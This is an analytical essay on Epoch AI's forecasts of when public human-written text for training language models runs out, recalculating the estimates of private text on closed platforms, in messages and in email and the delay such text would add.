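# Pablo Villalobos on private and proprietary text as training data for language models

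## The forecast of when public text runs out, and what it leaves out

Language models learn from text, and developers have trained each generation on far more of it than the last. People write new text much more slowly than that, so if the trend holds, the largest training datasets will at some point catch up with everything there is to read. Pablo Villalobos is the lead author of a forecast of when this happens. Villalobos, who studied mathematics and computer science, made it at Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that grew, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, out of a volunteer group that started collecting data on AI models in 2021. (GovAI's *Pablo Villalobos*, a staff page, gives the present job: Research Scholar at that AI governance nonprofit, working on threat modeling.)

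Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The same six people rewrote the paper in June 2024, and the new forecast has a central date of 2028, according to a summary by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), also titled *Will we run out of data?*. In that year (the exhaustion date), the largest training dataset would equal the usable stock of public human-written text, provided datasets keep growing as they had up to 2024.

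Past that point, co-author Tamay Besiroglu told Fortune (2024), "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". Some progress would still be possible. Developers could keep enlarging models while holding the dataset fixed, and Villalobos and colleagues think this could bring gains up to about 100 times as much training compute before they flatten out. They also expected the industry to find substitutes, such as text that models generate themselves.

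### What counts as public

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, usually a word or a piece of one. In a sample of clean web pages, Villalobos and colleagues found about 4.4 characters per token and 5.5 per word, counting the space, so they use 0.8 words per token throughout. Below, T means trillion tokens unless followed by "words", and 1,000T is a quadrillion.

The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines list. The deep web is online content that search engines cannot reach, most of it on platforms that require a login, such as Facebook and Instagram. Non-public text is a broader category that covers all text outside the indexed web, including private messages, email and internal company records. Proprietary text is non-public text that a company holds and controls access to, so an unpublished diary on someone's laptop is non-public but not proprietary.

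### The 2024 model

Nobody publishes the size of the indexed web, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from Google. They took 100 words of varying rarity, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from individual words are noisy, so they used the median over all 100, which was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. In tokens, the central estimate is 510T, or roughly 2,000 tokens a page, and the interval runs from 130T to 2,100T.

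This measurement is shaky, and the authors give some of the reasons. They took Google's result counts from its programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. The sample may also contain too much English. If only 20% of the web is in English, rather than the 45% found in Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), the true total would be up to 2.25 times larger. Both errors fit within the stated interval, but its upper end is 16 times its lower end.

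Most of those 510T tokens are not worth training on. Filtering for quality keeps between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text. Pulling in the other direction, a model can read the same text more than once and still learn from it, and the authors value that repetition at a factor of two to five. What remains after both adjustments is the effective stock, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 300T, with a 90% interval from 100T to 1,000T. The multiplication is easy to redo:

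- low: 510T × 0.1 × 2 ≈ 100T
- high: 510T × 0.4 × 5 ≈ 1,000T

These ends match the published interval almost exactly, which is a little surprising, because the sum ignores the uncertainty in the 510T itself. (Extreme values of all three inputs rarely coincide, so the real interval need not be much wider.)

On the demand side, the training datasets of leading models were growing by 0.38 OOM a year, or about 2.4 times. If S is the effective stock, D the largest dataset so far and g the growth rate in OOM a year, the wait until exhaustion is

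years = log₁₀(S / D) / g

Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, used 15T tokens. A stock of 300T is 20 times that, or 1.3 orders of magnitude more, so public text would run out 3.4 years later, in autumn 2027. With a stock of 400T, it would run out at the start of 2028.

The larger number has some claim to be the right one. Villalobos and colleagues write that there is enough data for a training run of 5×10²⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP), a level they expected developers to reach in 2028. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of a given compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of that size would need about 400T tokens. The gap between 300T and 400T is probably just growth in the web between 2024 and 2028. In a report of August 2024 on the limits to scaling, Epoch AI projected that the indexed web would grow by 50% by 2030,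 which would carry 300T to about 390T by 2028. (The growth is itself an assumption. Google's index has wandered around a stable average for a decade, perhaps because old links die about as fast as new pages appear.)

The published model combines an extrapolation of past dataset sizes with a projection in which the best dataset size rises with the square root of available compute. Its 80% interval for when public text runs out is 2026 to 2032. The simpler straight-line formula gives mid-2026 for a stock of 100T tokens, which agrees with the early end of that interval, but only early 2029 for 1,000T. A date as late as 2032 therefore requires slower dataset growth as well as a large stock.

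Developers were already overtraining models, which brings the forecast date forward. Overtraining means training a small model on more data than the efficient ratio calls for, and a company with many users may prefer it because a smaller model costs less to run. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the usual 20. At a fixed compute budget, raising the ratio by a factor of k raises the dataset size by a factor of √k. Overtraining by a factor of five therefore takes 2.2 times the data, an increase of 0.35 OOM. With datasets growing by 0.38 OOM a year, that brings exhaustion forward by about eleven months, and Villalobos and colleagues give 2027 for this case. For a factor of 100 they give 2025, which is consistent with the same calculation, since needing ten times the data brings exhaustion forward by 2.6 years.

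### How the forecast has held up

No new estimate of the stock has replaced the 2024 one. Epoch AI's August 2024 report kept the indexed web at about 500T and, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year, put the "data wall" for text about five years away, or around 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, repeated the range of 100T to 1,000T and concluded that training runs could use all public human text before 2030. The April to November 2026 entries in *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its work, include studies of chips, data centers and computing capacity but no new count of text.

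The growth rate has moved, though. *AI in 2030* has datasets growing 2.7 times a year, and Epoch AI's page on dataset trends has 3.7 times. That page also lists individual models, which allows a check. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, trained on 36T tokens. That is 2.4 times Llama 3's 15T, one year later, and so right on the line Villalobos and colleagues drew. Starting again from Qwen3, the three growth rates give these dates:

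| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Reaches 300T | Reaches 400T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 times | Villalobos and colleagues | autumn 2027 | early 2028 |
| 2.7 times | Epoch AI, 2025 report | mid-2027 | autumn 2027 |
| 3.7 times | Epoch AI, trends page | end of 2026 | early 2027 |

The 3.7 rate appears above a list of models going back to 2010, and the increase from Llama 3 to Qwen3 gives little reason to think growth is still that fast. One entry does suggest fast growth, the 150T listed for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. If that figure is right, one developer was already within a factor of two or three of the whole stock. But the list gives 23T for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day, and the 150T figure may have been inferred from a compute estimate, so it would be rash to rely on it.

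Public text may also run out later than forecast, because training compute has been shifting toward reasoning. In this kind of training, models practice on problems with checkable answers, which requires little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, started from tens of millions of human-written tokens and produced trillions of machine-written ones. Datasets could keep growing while the amount of human-written text in them levels off.

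### The 2022 version, and the private text inside it

The first version of the forecast split text into two stocks. High-quality text meant books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and web pages that had passed some filter, such as upvotes from readers. Villalobos and colleagues estimated this stock at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Low-quality text was everything else people write online, estimated at around 740 trillion words, with an interval covering three orders of magnitude. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which summarizes that version, gives median exhaustion dates of 2024 for high-quality text and of 2032 or 2040 for low-quality text, depending on the projection method. Roughly, high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Villalobos and colleagues did not treat this as a prediction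 that AI would stall. In a poll, Epoch staff gave about a 20% chance that lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

Two findings from 2023 raised the estimate of the high-quality stock. Carefully filtered web pages train models at least as well as curated collections, which multiplied the stock by five. Training on the same text repeatedly does little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Together they raise the original 10T to between 100T and 250T, most of the way to the new estimate of 300T. The full thirtyfold increase is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. With training datasets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that delays the forecast date by nearly four years, from 2024 to 2028.

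The first forecast's projection of dataset growth was about right, but its authors counted too little text as usable. Llama 3's 15T tokens are 12 trillion words, so in April 2024 a training dataset passed the 9 trillion words they had counted as high-quality, about when they said one would. The 2028 date could be wrong for the same reason, and non-public text is one of the sources that might add to the usable supply.

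The 2022 version did count some private text, mixed in with public text. About half of a typical high-quality dataset was user-written material from the open web. For the low-quality stock, the paper averaged five estimates, and only two of them (Common Crawl and the indexed web) were limited to pages anyone can find. A third added up YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, then scaled the total to the whole internet. Its upper figure for Twitter, 20 trillion words a year, is about double what 500 million tweets a day at 50 words each would produce. A fourth multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words each a year, a range justified in a footnote partly by counting text messages. The fifth was based on the assumption that digital devices process between 0.5% and 50% of all human speech and writing, including phone calls and messages.

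Villalobos and his co-authors thought a single rich company such as Google could obtain 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together could obtain 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion, the top of the range, would take a worldwide effort to record messages, calls and video meetings, which they regarded as far outside anything politically acceptable. The 2022 forecast therefore included private text but did not list it separately, so a reader cannot subtract it.

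### Why the 2024 forecast stops at public text

In the revision, Villalobos and colleagues forecast public human text alone, and they give three reasons. Text is the main material for training leading models and the most likely to run short. Synthetic data had been shown to work only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding. Non-public data, such as instant messages, seemed unlikely to be used at scale because it raises legal issues and is split among competing companies. Only the last reason concerns private text. It is a judgment about what companies will be able to do and does not depend on how much text there is.

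Section 3.3 briefly considers private text as a way around the bottleneck. It says that closed platforms and messaging apps could raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, then gives reasons to doubt that developers could use it all. The 3 quadrillion is a raw count, comparable to the 510T tokens of the indexed web rather than the effective 300T. The impact statement near the end of the paper is more positive about the value of this text, calling it a potentially "significant and valuable resource", but adds that the privacy risks may outweigh the benefits. Appendix C gives the estimates for social platforms, instant messages and email, but has no figure for internal company records.

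## How the paper counts closed platforms, messages and email

The estimates in Appendix C multiply how many people use a service by how much each of them writes and for how many years. Villalobos and colleagues print nearly all the inputs, so anyone can redo the calculations, and several give results that differ from the paper's. Below, "recalculated" marks a figure that is not in the paper but follows from its inputs or their sources. The blog Educating Silicon published another estimate for comparison in May 2024, a month before the revised forecast, covering all the text in the world, including private text.

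### Closed platforms

Villalobos and colleagues look at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and add Reddit, which is public and indexed, as a sanity check. For each platform,

stock = users × posts per user per year × tokens per post × years

The paper then divides the estimated amount of text on the platform by the platform's share of worldwide web traffic. Facebook gets 3.6% of traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, the whole web holds about 28 times as much text as Facebook.

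| Platform | Stock | Share of traffic | Scaled to the whole web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100T | 3.6% | 3,000T |
| Instagram | 8T | 1.5% | 580T |
| Twitter | 17T | 1.3% | 1,370T |
| Reddit | 0.6T | 0.44% | 140T |
| Geometric mean | | | 760T |

The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four totals, gives a single large value less weight than an ordinary average, which would be about 1,270T. Villalobos and his co-authors expect these numbers to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

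Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average make one post and five comments a month. A post has 60 tokens and a comment 26, so each user writes 60 + 5 × 26 = 190 tokens a month, and all of them together write

3 billion × 190 × 12 = 6.8T tokens a year

The paper rounds this yearly figure up to 10T and multiplies it by ten years. Without the rounding, the stock would be 68T instead of 100T, and the scaled total would be 1,900T instead of 3,000T. The calculation also overstates the stock by treating Facebook as if it had been at its full size for all ten years, when Educating Silicon puts it at 1.5 billion users in 2015.

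The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The post and comment lengths come from the dataset in *Social Emotion Mining Techniques for Facebook Posts Reaction Prediction* (Krebs, Lubascher and colleagues, 2017), which contains about 70,000 posts from the customer service pages of 12 large retailers, such as Tesco and Walmart. People probably write more when complaining to a supermarket than when captioning a holiday photo. Villalobos and colleagues concede that the sample might be unrepresentative but doubt that it is far off. Educating Silicon uses 17.5 words a post, or about 22 tokens, which is close to a third of their figure.

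However, the posting rates may be too low. Facebook users in a Pew Research Center sample averaged nine status updates and 21 comments a month, which would make the stock almost six times larger, though Pew's users may well have been more active than the worldwide average. The paper's rates come from a page that DataReportal keeps updating, and the March 2025 version, *Facebook Users, Stats, Data & Trends for 2025*, no longer has any. The paper's rates could be medians, like the "typical user" figures in Statista's *Median Facebook activity frequency in Norway in June 2021*. If so, multiplying them by the number of users gives too small a total, because a few heavy posters write far more than the median user.

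Educating Silicon estimates 140T tokens for Facebook using a different method. Facebook reported 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, and extrapolating gives up to 6 trillion by 2024. The paper's rates imply only 360 billion posts in ten years, plus 1.8 trillion comments, which the blog probably leaves out. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the paper assumes fewer but longer posts than the blog does. Adding the paper's comments to the blog's posts gives between 90T and 190T, depending on whether there are 2 or 6 trillion posts, so 100T still looks like a fair guess.

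For the other three platforms, the printed inputs do not produce the printed totals.

Instagram users make 66,000 posts a minute, which the paper converts to "about 100 million per year". The correct figure is about 100 million per day, or about 35 billion per year. At 8 to 16 tokens a post, that comes to between 0.3T and 0.6T tokens a year, below the paper's estimate of 0.8T.

On Twitter, 300 million users posting 1.3 times a day at 7 tokens a tweet write about 1.0T tokens a year, but the paper's figure is 1.5T. The implied 390 million tweets a day is about right, even though the paper multiplies monthly users by a rate calculated per person tweeting that day. That rate comes from GDELT Project's *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution 2012-2020* (2020). The update, GDELT Project's *Visualizing A Decade Of Twitter's Evolution* (2022), shows around 300 million people sending around 400 million tweets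 on a typical day. The project also measures the volume of new text directly, leaving out retweets, usernames and links. It found 11 gigabytes a day in 2019, 15 during the early pandemic and 12.8 in 2022, which is 1.0T to 1.4T tokens a year at 4 bytes a token. Twelve years at 1.0T a year give 12T, close to the 11T that Educating Silicon calculates from tweet counts and lengths.

The paper's estimate for Reddit is the furthest off. Its 60,000 posts and 500,000 comments a day, at 48 and 21 tokens each, make about 5 billion tokens a year, but the paper gives 75 billion. Both daily counts seem to be missing a zero. Baumgartner's *Reddit May 2019 Submissions* describes an archive of 19.5 million posts for that month, or about 630,000 a day. With the zeros restored, Reddit produces 49 billion tokens a year. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), which the paper cites for its counts, covers 651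 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019, or about 150 billion tokens. Four more years at 49 billion bring the total to about 350 billion, compared with the paper's 600 billion.

Applying the same traffic shares to the recalculated stocks gives 1,900T for Facebook, 280T for Instagram, 920T for Twitter and 80T for Reddit, with a geometric mean of 440T. But Reddit is a public site and has no obvious place in an average meant to measure closed platforms. Without it, the published mean rises from 760T to about 1,300T, and the recalculated mean rises from 440T to about 790T. Fixing the arithmetic and dropping Reddit therefore nearly cancel out, leaving a mean close to the published 760T.

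Scaling by traffic is a bigger problem than any of these slips. If text were proportional to traffic, all four platforms would give the same total, but the largest total is 21 times the smallest. People visit Instagram, for example, mainly for pictures. Scaling up from Reddit, the sanity check, gives 140T tokens for the whole web, while the paper's estimate for the indexed web alone is 510T.

The paper probably also counts some text twice. The shares are of all web traffic, so dividing by them estimates the text on the whole web, including public pages. Villalobos and colleagues label the result "deep web" and later add it to the indexed web. If the 760T covers the whole web, only 250T is left for closed platforms, though both numbers are too uncertain for the subtraction to mean much.

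### Instant messages

In 2020, Meta's messaging apps, including WhatsApp and Messenger, handled 100 billion messages a day. Villalobos and colleagues take an average of 5.66 words per message, convert this to 4.5 tokens, and get 165T tokens a year and a stock of more than 1,000T tokens.

The paper converts words to tokens incorrectly. It multiplies 5.66 words per message by 0.8, but at 0.8 words per token it should divide, which gives 7.1 tokens per message and about 260T tokens a year. The effect on the stock is unclear because the paper does not state how many years the stock covers. Accumulating 1,000T tokens would take about six years at the published rate and about four at the recalculated one.

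The estimate may also overcount messages. Educating Silicon points out that companies do not say whether they count messages sent or received. If they count messages received, one message in a group of ten people counts nine times. The blog halves the count to allow for this. Halving 260T gives 130T, which is below the figure the paper started with.

The average length comes from Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues (2018), in *WhatsApp usage patterns and prediction of demographic characteristics*. They paid students $12 each to let software copy the message records from their phones, with the text scrambled so that nobody could read it. After exclusions, they had 6.4 million messages, sent and received by only 111 people aged 18 to 34. Of these messages, 58% were in groups of three or more. The researchers work in Israel, so much of the text was presumably in Hebrew, whereas the ratio of 0.8 words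 per token comes from English web pages.

Educating Silicon includes more apps (WeChat, iMessage and Snapchat as well as Meta's) and estimates about 290T tokens a year after the halving. It then assumes that companies store three quarters of messages and have about three years of them, which gives a stock of 650T. Most of the gap between this stock and the paper's therefore comes from the assumptions about how long companies keep messages, which neither source has data on.

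### Email

People receive over 300 billion emails a day, or roughly 100 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues suppose that 10% are unique, since most are advertisements and newsletters, and that a unique email has about 50 words, or 62.5 tokens:

100 trillion × 10% × 62.5 = 625T tokens

This is what people write in one year. Villalobos and his co-authors compare it with the stock of deep web text, which built up over a decade or more, and conclude that the two are of the same order of magnitude. This comparison understates email. If the average user keeps five years of email, as Educating Silicon guesses, the same inputs give a stock of more than 3,000T, as much as the paper's total for everything else.

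The blog's own stock is 1,200T, about 400T of it in Gmail, because it filters more strictly. It starts from 350 billion emails a day, removes 85% as spam, and removes 75% of the rest because one email often goes to several people. That leaves 11 billion a day, or about 3% of the total. (There is a slip here too. Removing 85% of 350 billion leaves 52 billion, and the blog continues with 45 billion. Without that slip and some later rounding, the stock would be about 1,600T.)

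The estimate for email depends most on the share of email that is unique, and nobody seems to have good data on that. The paper calls its figure of 10% conservative, but the assumptions in the blog Educating Silicon give a third of that. The blog also warns that the worldwide count of emails circulates online with no clear source. Even with the lower estimate, the blog counts more private text in email than in instant messages.

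| Tokens | Villalobos and colleagues | Recalculated | Educating Silicon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, stock | 100T | 68T | 140T |
| Twitter, stock | 17T | 12T | 11T |
| Messages, per year | 165T | 260T | 290T |
| Messages, stock | over 1,000T | | 650T |
| Email, per year | 625T | 680T | 240T |
| Email, stock | | over 3,000T | 1,200T |

The recalculated email figures use 300 billion emails a day without rounding the yearly number, and the stock assumes five years of storage.

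### The total of 3 quadrillion

In the main text, Villalobos and colleagues add up three round numbers: a quadrillion tokens for closed platforms, a quadrillion for messaging apps, and a "similarly-sized upper estimate" for the indexed web. Email is missing, and they do not explain why. The third number is also odd, because it matches neither their central estimate of 510T nor the upper end of their interval, 2,100T. With central estimates throughout, the sum is

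510T + 760T + 1,000T = 2,270T

Adding the 1,200T of stored email from Educating Silicon brings the total to about 3,500T. So 3 quadrillion is a reasonable figure for the whole, even though the parts are rough and one of the largest is missing. The blog's total for "all text everywhere" is about 2,000T, and email makes up more than half of that.

The ratio of private to public text is much less stable. In the published sum, non-public text is twice the size of the indexed web. With central estimates it is 3.5 times, and with stored email almost six times. (Villalobos later gave Nature (2024) a lower figure, one quadrillion tokens, for proprietary text.)

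The paper also has an estimate for the whole web, public and closed, of 3,100T, with a 95% interval from 1,900T to 5,200T. Nature reported it as the total stock of text on the internet. It is tempting to read this as confirmation of the 3 quadrillion, since the method looks quite different. Villalobos and colleagues start from the amount of text that people uploaded in 2024, which they put at 180T to 500T tokens. They assume that the average user has always written at the same rate, and add up all the earlier years in proportion to the number of users:

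S = D × ∫ U(x) / U(2024) dx, from 1950 to 2024

Here D is the amount uploaded in 2024 and U(x) is the number of internet users in year x. The paper models U as world population multiplied by an S-shaped curve that is near zero in 1950 and reaches 50% in 2016. The integral converts all past internet use into years of use at the 2024 level. Recalculating it gives 11 or 12 such years, while the published totals imply slightly over ten.

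The result then depends entirely on D, which comes from the platform statistics in Appendix C. The paper does not show how it gets from those statistics to 180T, but two different calculations give roughly that figure. Adding the yearly text from the four platforms and from Meta's messages gives 177T. Leaving out messages and dividing the platforms' text by their combined 6.8% of traffic gives 181T. In neither case would the similarity between the 3,100T and the 3 quadrillion be independent confirmation. If the paper used the first calculation, both figures rest on the same inputs and were bound to be similar. If it used the second, the 3,100T contains no private messages, and its match with a total that is one third messages is a coincidence.

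Villalobos and his co-authors tested the shape of their growth model on monthly posts to Reddit. An exponential multiplied by an S-curve fit the slowdown of recent years better than either curve alone. This supports the way they spread text over time, but it cannot show whether 180T or 500T is the right amount for 2024.

### Text that is not in the count

Like Appendix C, Educating Silicon gives no figure for company documents. It argues that they contain much less text in total than email, since people write far more emails than documents. That seems right, but a memo or an engineering report is likely to be more useful for training than most email.

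Villalobos and colleagues do not count paywalled and other hard-to-reach archives separately either. In principle, scaling by traffic covers them. In practice it would miss most of their text, because a court archive can hold a great deal and get few visitors. Educating Silicon has sizes for several such collections:

- every book ever published: 21T tokens
- private computer code: 20T
- US federal court documents: 2.7T, at 10 cents a page, or about $1 billion for the full set
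- academic articles, many of them behind paywalls: 1T

Together these come to about 45T tokens, or three times the dataset for Llama 3. That is very little next to a quadrillion messages' worth of tokens, but a far larger share of it is edited, informative prose or working code.

Villalobos and colleagues also do not estimate how much text people write to AI systems, though they mention that models might learn from it. They cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. If users typed one word for every ten they received, which is a guess, OpenAI alone was getting about 4.6T tokens of human writing a year, more than four times the recalculated figure for Twitter.

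## How many years the extra text would add

Private text would delay when developers run out of training data by less than its size suggests, because datasets grow exponentially. If developers use 2.4 times as much text each year as the year before, doubling the web's supply of text would give them only about ten more months.

The simple formula for the wait until exhaustion, log₁₀(S / D) / g, treats the stock of text as fixed. Villalobos and colleagues have it growing by 0% to 10% a year, and the middle of that range is about 0.02 OOM. If datasets grow by g OOM a year and the stock by s, the gap between them closes by g − s each year. Multiplying the stock by k widens the gap by log₁₀(k), so

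delay in years = log₁₀(k) / (g − s)

With 0.38 for datasets and 0.02 for the stock, this gives:

- 1.5 times the text: 0.5 years
- twice the text: 0.8 years
- three times the text: 1.3 years
- ten times the text: 2.8 years

The growth of the stock hardly matters. Anywhere between 0% and 10% a year, tripling the text gives 1.3 or 1.4 years.

The formula depends only on the ratio k, so raw token counts are enough. The adjustments for quality and repetition apply to both kinds of text and cancel out. This optimistically assumes that filtering keeps the same share of private text as of web pages.

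### Checking the published delays

Villalobos and his co-authors give three different delays. They say instant messages would add less than one year. They reason that messages would increase the combined text of the indexed and deep web by 50%, and the formula gives a delay of half a year for that increase.

Villalobos and his coauthors estimate that all the extra text together would add about a year and a half. In their round numbers, it triples the stock from one quadrillion tokens to three, and the formula gives 1.3 years for a tripling, which is close to their estimate. In their full model, dataset growth also slows as computing power gets harder to expand, which would lengthen the delay a little.

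The third delay is too long for the amount of text involved. Appendix C describes the deep web as "roughly comparable" in size to the indexed web and estimates that it would delay the bottleneck by "a couple years". Doubling the stock would add 0.8 years, and adding the paper's central estimate of 760T to the indexed web's 510T would add 1.1. A two-year delay would require about five times as much text. It would also be longer than the paper's delay for the deep web and messages combined, so "a couple years" is probably loose wording.

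The delay each source adds depends on the order in which they are counted. Messages add 1.3 years to the indexed web alone, but only 0.7 if the closed platforms are counted first, because the stock is already larger by then. Together, the two add 1.8 years on central estimates, or 2.3 with the 1,200T of stored email that the paper leaves out. On raw counts, the published figure of a year and a half is a bit low.

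In December 2024, Villalobos told Nature that proprietary text would delay the bottleneck by a year and a half, even if a single AI got all of it without copyright or privacy problems. He said a tenfold increase in the stock would add around three years, which matches the formula's 2.8 years.

One extra quadrillion tokens in Nature gives the same delay as two extra quadrillion in the paper, probably because the starting stocks are different. Adding two quadrillion tokens to one quadrillion triples the text, and adding one quadrillion to the central estimate of 510 trillion almost exactly triples it too. The Nature figure does not seem to include a discount for quality. Villalobos reportedly took into account that much proprietary text is poor or duplicated, but the formula gives only 1.3 years with every token counted at full value.

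All these delays would be shorter if the public web is larger than 510T tokens, and some recent evidence suggests it is. Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion pages for its model MAI-Thinking-1 and had 794 billion left after blocking unwanted sites, such as those with adult or pirated content, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). That is about three times the 250 billion pages that Villalobos and his co-authors estimated for Google's index. At 2,000 tokens a page, the remaining pages would contain about 1,600T tokens, though a good part of that is probably duplicates. Adding the same platforms and messages to 1,600T would roughly double the stock, for a delay of 0.9 years instead of 1.8.

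### Discounting the private text

If a token of private text is worth a quarter as much as a token of web text, the 1,760T tokens on closed platforms and in messages count as 440T, and the delay falls from 1.8 years to about nine months. It falls by less than three quarters because the first tokens added contribute the most to the delay. With the paper's round numbers, the same discount leaves a delay of half a year.

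A developer is also unlikely to get everything. Facebook's posts and comments, at the published 100T, would add a fifth to the indexed web and delay exhaustion by 0.2 years, or eleven weeks; the recalculated 68T would delay it by eight weeks. Meta could gain much more time by using its messages, since the paper's entire message count comes from Meta's apps. Facebook, Instagram and those messages together would give the company 1.4 years, if it could use them all.

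Discounting for quality can also favor private text. Educating Silicon's estimates for books, private code, court documents and academic articles total 45T tokens, which would add only five weeks on raw counts. But if quality filters keep 20% of the indexed web, only about 100T of its tokens are worth using. If nearly all of the 45T passes the same filters, it would add more than five months, twice as much as Facebook would. That is an upper limit, because developers already train on some of these books and articles.

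### How fast datasets are growing

Every delay so far assumes that dataset sizes grow by 0.38 OOM a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated this rate by fitting a line to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.48. Across that interval, tripling the stock adds between 1.0 and 1.9 years.

Recent disclosures point to slower growth. Alibaba's Qwen3 and the later Qwen3-Max, both released in 2025, each used 36T tokens. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 16T. Microsoft's figure in June 2026 was 30T, also below Qwen3's. The largest figure a developer has clearly disclosed is 45T, for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, that total includes images, audio and video, so the amount of text is smaller.

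If datasets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15T, the largest would have passed 100T by the time Inkling came out. Going from 15T to 45T in 27 months is only 0.21 OOM a year, or 1.6 times. The table shows the delay at each growth rate. The fourth row assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's August 2024 report, and that dataset size grows as the square root of compute.

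| Dataset growth per year | Source of the rate | 1.5 times the text | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 times | Epoch AI, trends page | 0.3 years | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2.7 times | Epoch AI, 2025 report | 0.4 years | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 times | Villalobos and colleagues | 0.5 years | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 times | Fourfold growth in compute | 0.6 years | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
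| 1.6 times | Llama 3 to Inkling | 0.9 years | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

At the slowest rate, with datasets growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, private text would add almost twice as many years as Villalobos estimated. It would also be less urgently needed, because datasets starting from Inkling's 45T would not reach 300T until late 2030, giving developers more time to find something better than private messages.

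The slowdown is weak evidence, though, because the leading labs do not disclose their dataset sizes. Nature noted this about OpenAI's o1, and Villalobos and his co-authors left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their trend for the same reason. The models with known dataset sizes are mostly open ones, and Thinking Machines says its own, Inkling, is not the strongest model available. A leading lab could well have trained on 100T tokens without telling anyone, since at a given model size this takes only about twice the compute of training on 45T.

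### Private text in Epoch AI's later reports

Epoch AI's later work on scaling says little about private text. The August 2024 report says the stock of text could be as low as 100T for ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, or as high as 3,000T "if also accounting for private data". No other figure explicitly includes private text. In a note, Epoch AI says it ignores "more exotic" sources, including personal correspondence, which "might enable even further gains". The report's explanation of how the usable supply could reach 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030 starts from the indexed web and adds images and video.

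*AI in 2030* has no estimate for private text. Epoch AI expects developers to turn to multimodal and synthetic data as public text runs short, and suggests that multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. The 2024 report gave a more cautious estimate, that it might triple the stock. Even a tripling would add 1.3 years, the same as all private text would add by Villalobos and his co-authors' round numbers, and the images and videos are already public. This helps explain why private text dropped out of the discussion, although nobody knows how well learning from video carries over to language.

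### The claim that a million times more data exists

Trask and Strahm, writing for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reject the idea that data is running out. According to IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), the world has digitized 180 to 200 zettabytes of data, where a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The largest training dataset in their comparison, 30T tokens for a version of Meta's Llama 4, takes up about 180 terabytes. They conclude that AI developers have an access problem rather than a shortage. (The title is too modest for these figures, since 180 zettabytes is a billion times 180 terabytes.)

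At 4 bytes a token, the indexed web takes up about 2,000 terabytes. The world's data is 90 million times as large, and if all of it were usable text, developers would run out of training text 22 years later than forecast.

But hardly any of the 180 zettabytes is text. The indexed web, closed platforms, messages and stored email come to about 3,500T tokens, or 14,000 terabytes, which is one part in 13 million of the total. Even if these estimates miss 99% of the world's text, text would still be less than 0.001% of the total.

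The rest is presumably video, images, machine logs and copies of all of these. IFP does not break the total down by type, and Villalobos and colleagues found the same problem with an older estimate of 33 zettabytes from the research firm IDC. That estimate covered all the data that people and machines "created, captured, or replicated" in a year, so it included duplicates and did not separate text from video. Video takes up many bytes relative to what a language model might learn from it. A second of high-definition video needs very roughly a million bytes, while Villalobos and his co-authors count it as equivalent to 30 tokens, or 120 bytes of text.

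Trask and Strahm could reply that their argument does not depend on text. The data they have in mind includes health records, financial transactions, sensor readings and supply chain information, which organizations keep accurate because they rely on it. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, has made a similar point about untapped data in health care, education and the environment. Villalobos told Nature that some learning seems to transfer between types of data, but that he was "not very hopeful about that approach". His doubt seems right for general language models. A hospital's blood test results could train an excellent diagnostic model but do very little for one that writes legal briefs. Such data may be very valuable, but comparing bytes does not show how many years of scaling it would add.

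The essay's proposal for getting access, attribution-based control, is more interesting than its headline number. Trask and Strahm argue that owners hold data back because selling it means giving each buyer a copy, which the buyer can then use for anything, including competing with the seller. Under their scheme, owners would decide which of an AI system's predictions their data supports, and users would decide which sources to draw on. Owners could then charge for each use, much as musicians earn royalties.

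This requires keeping each source's contribution separate. One way is to split a model into parts, each trained on one owner's data. Another is to leave the data in the owner's database, where the model can look things up. Encryption and protected hardware would stop the other parties from reading the data during training or use. Trask and Strahm want the US defense research agency DARPA to assemble a working system, as it did with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The National Science Foundation would then subsidize early users, and the standards agency NIST would write common rules.

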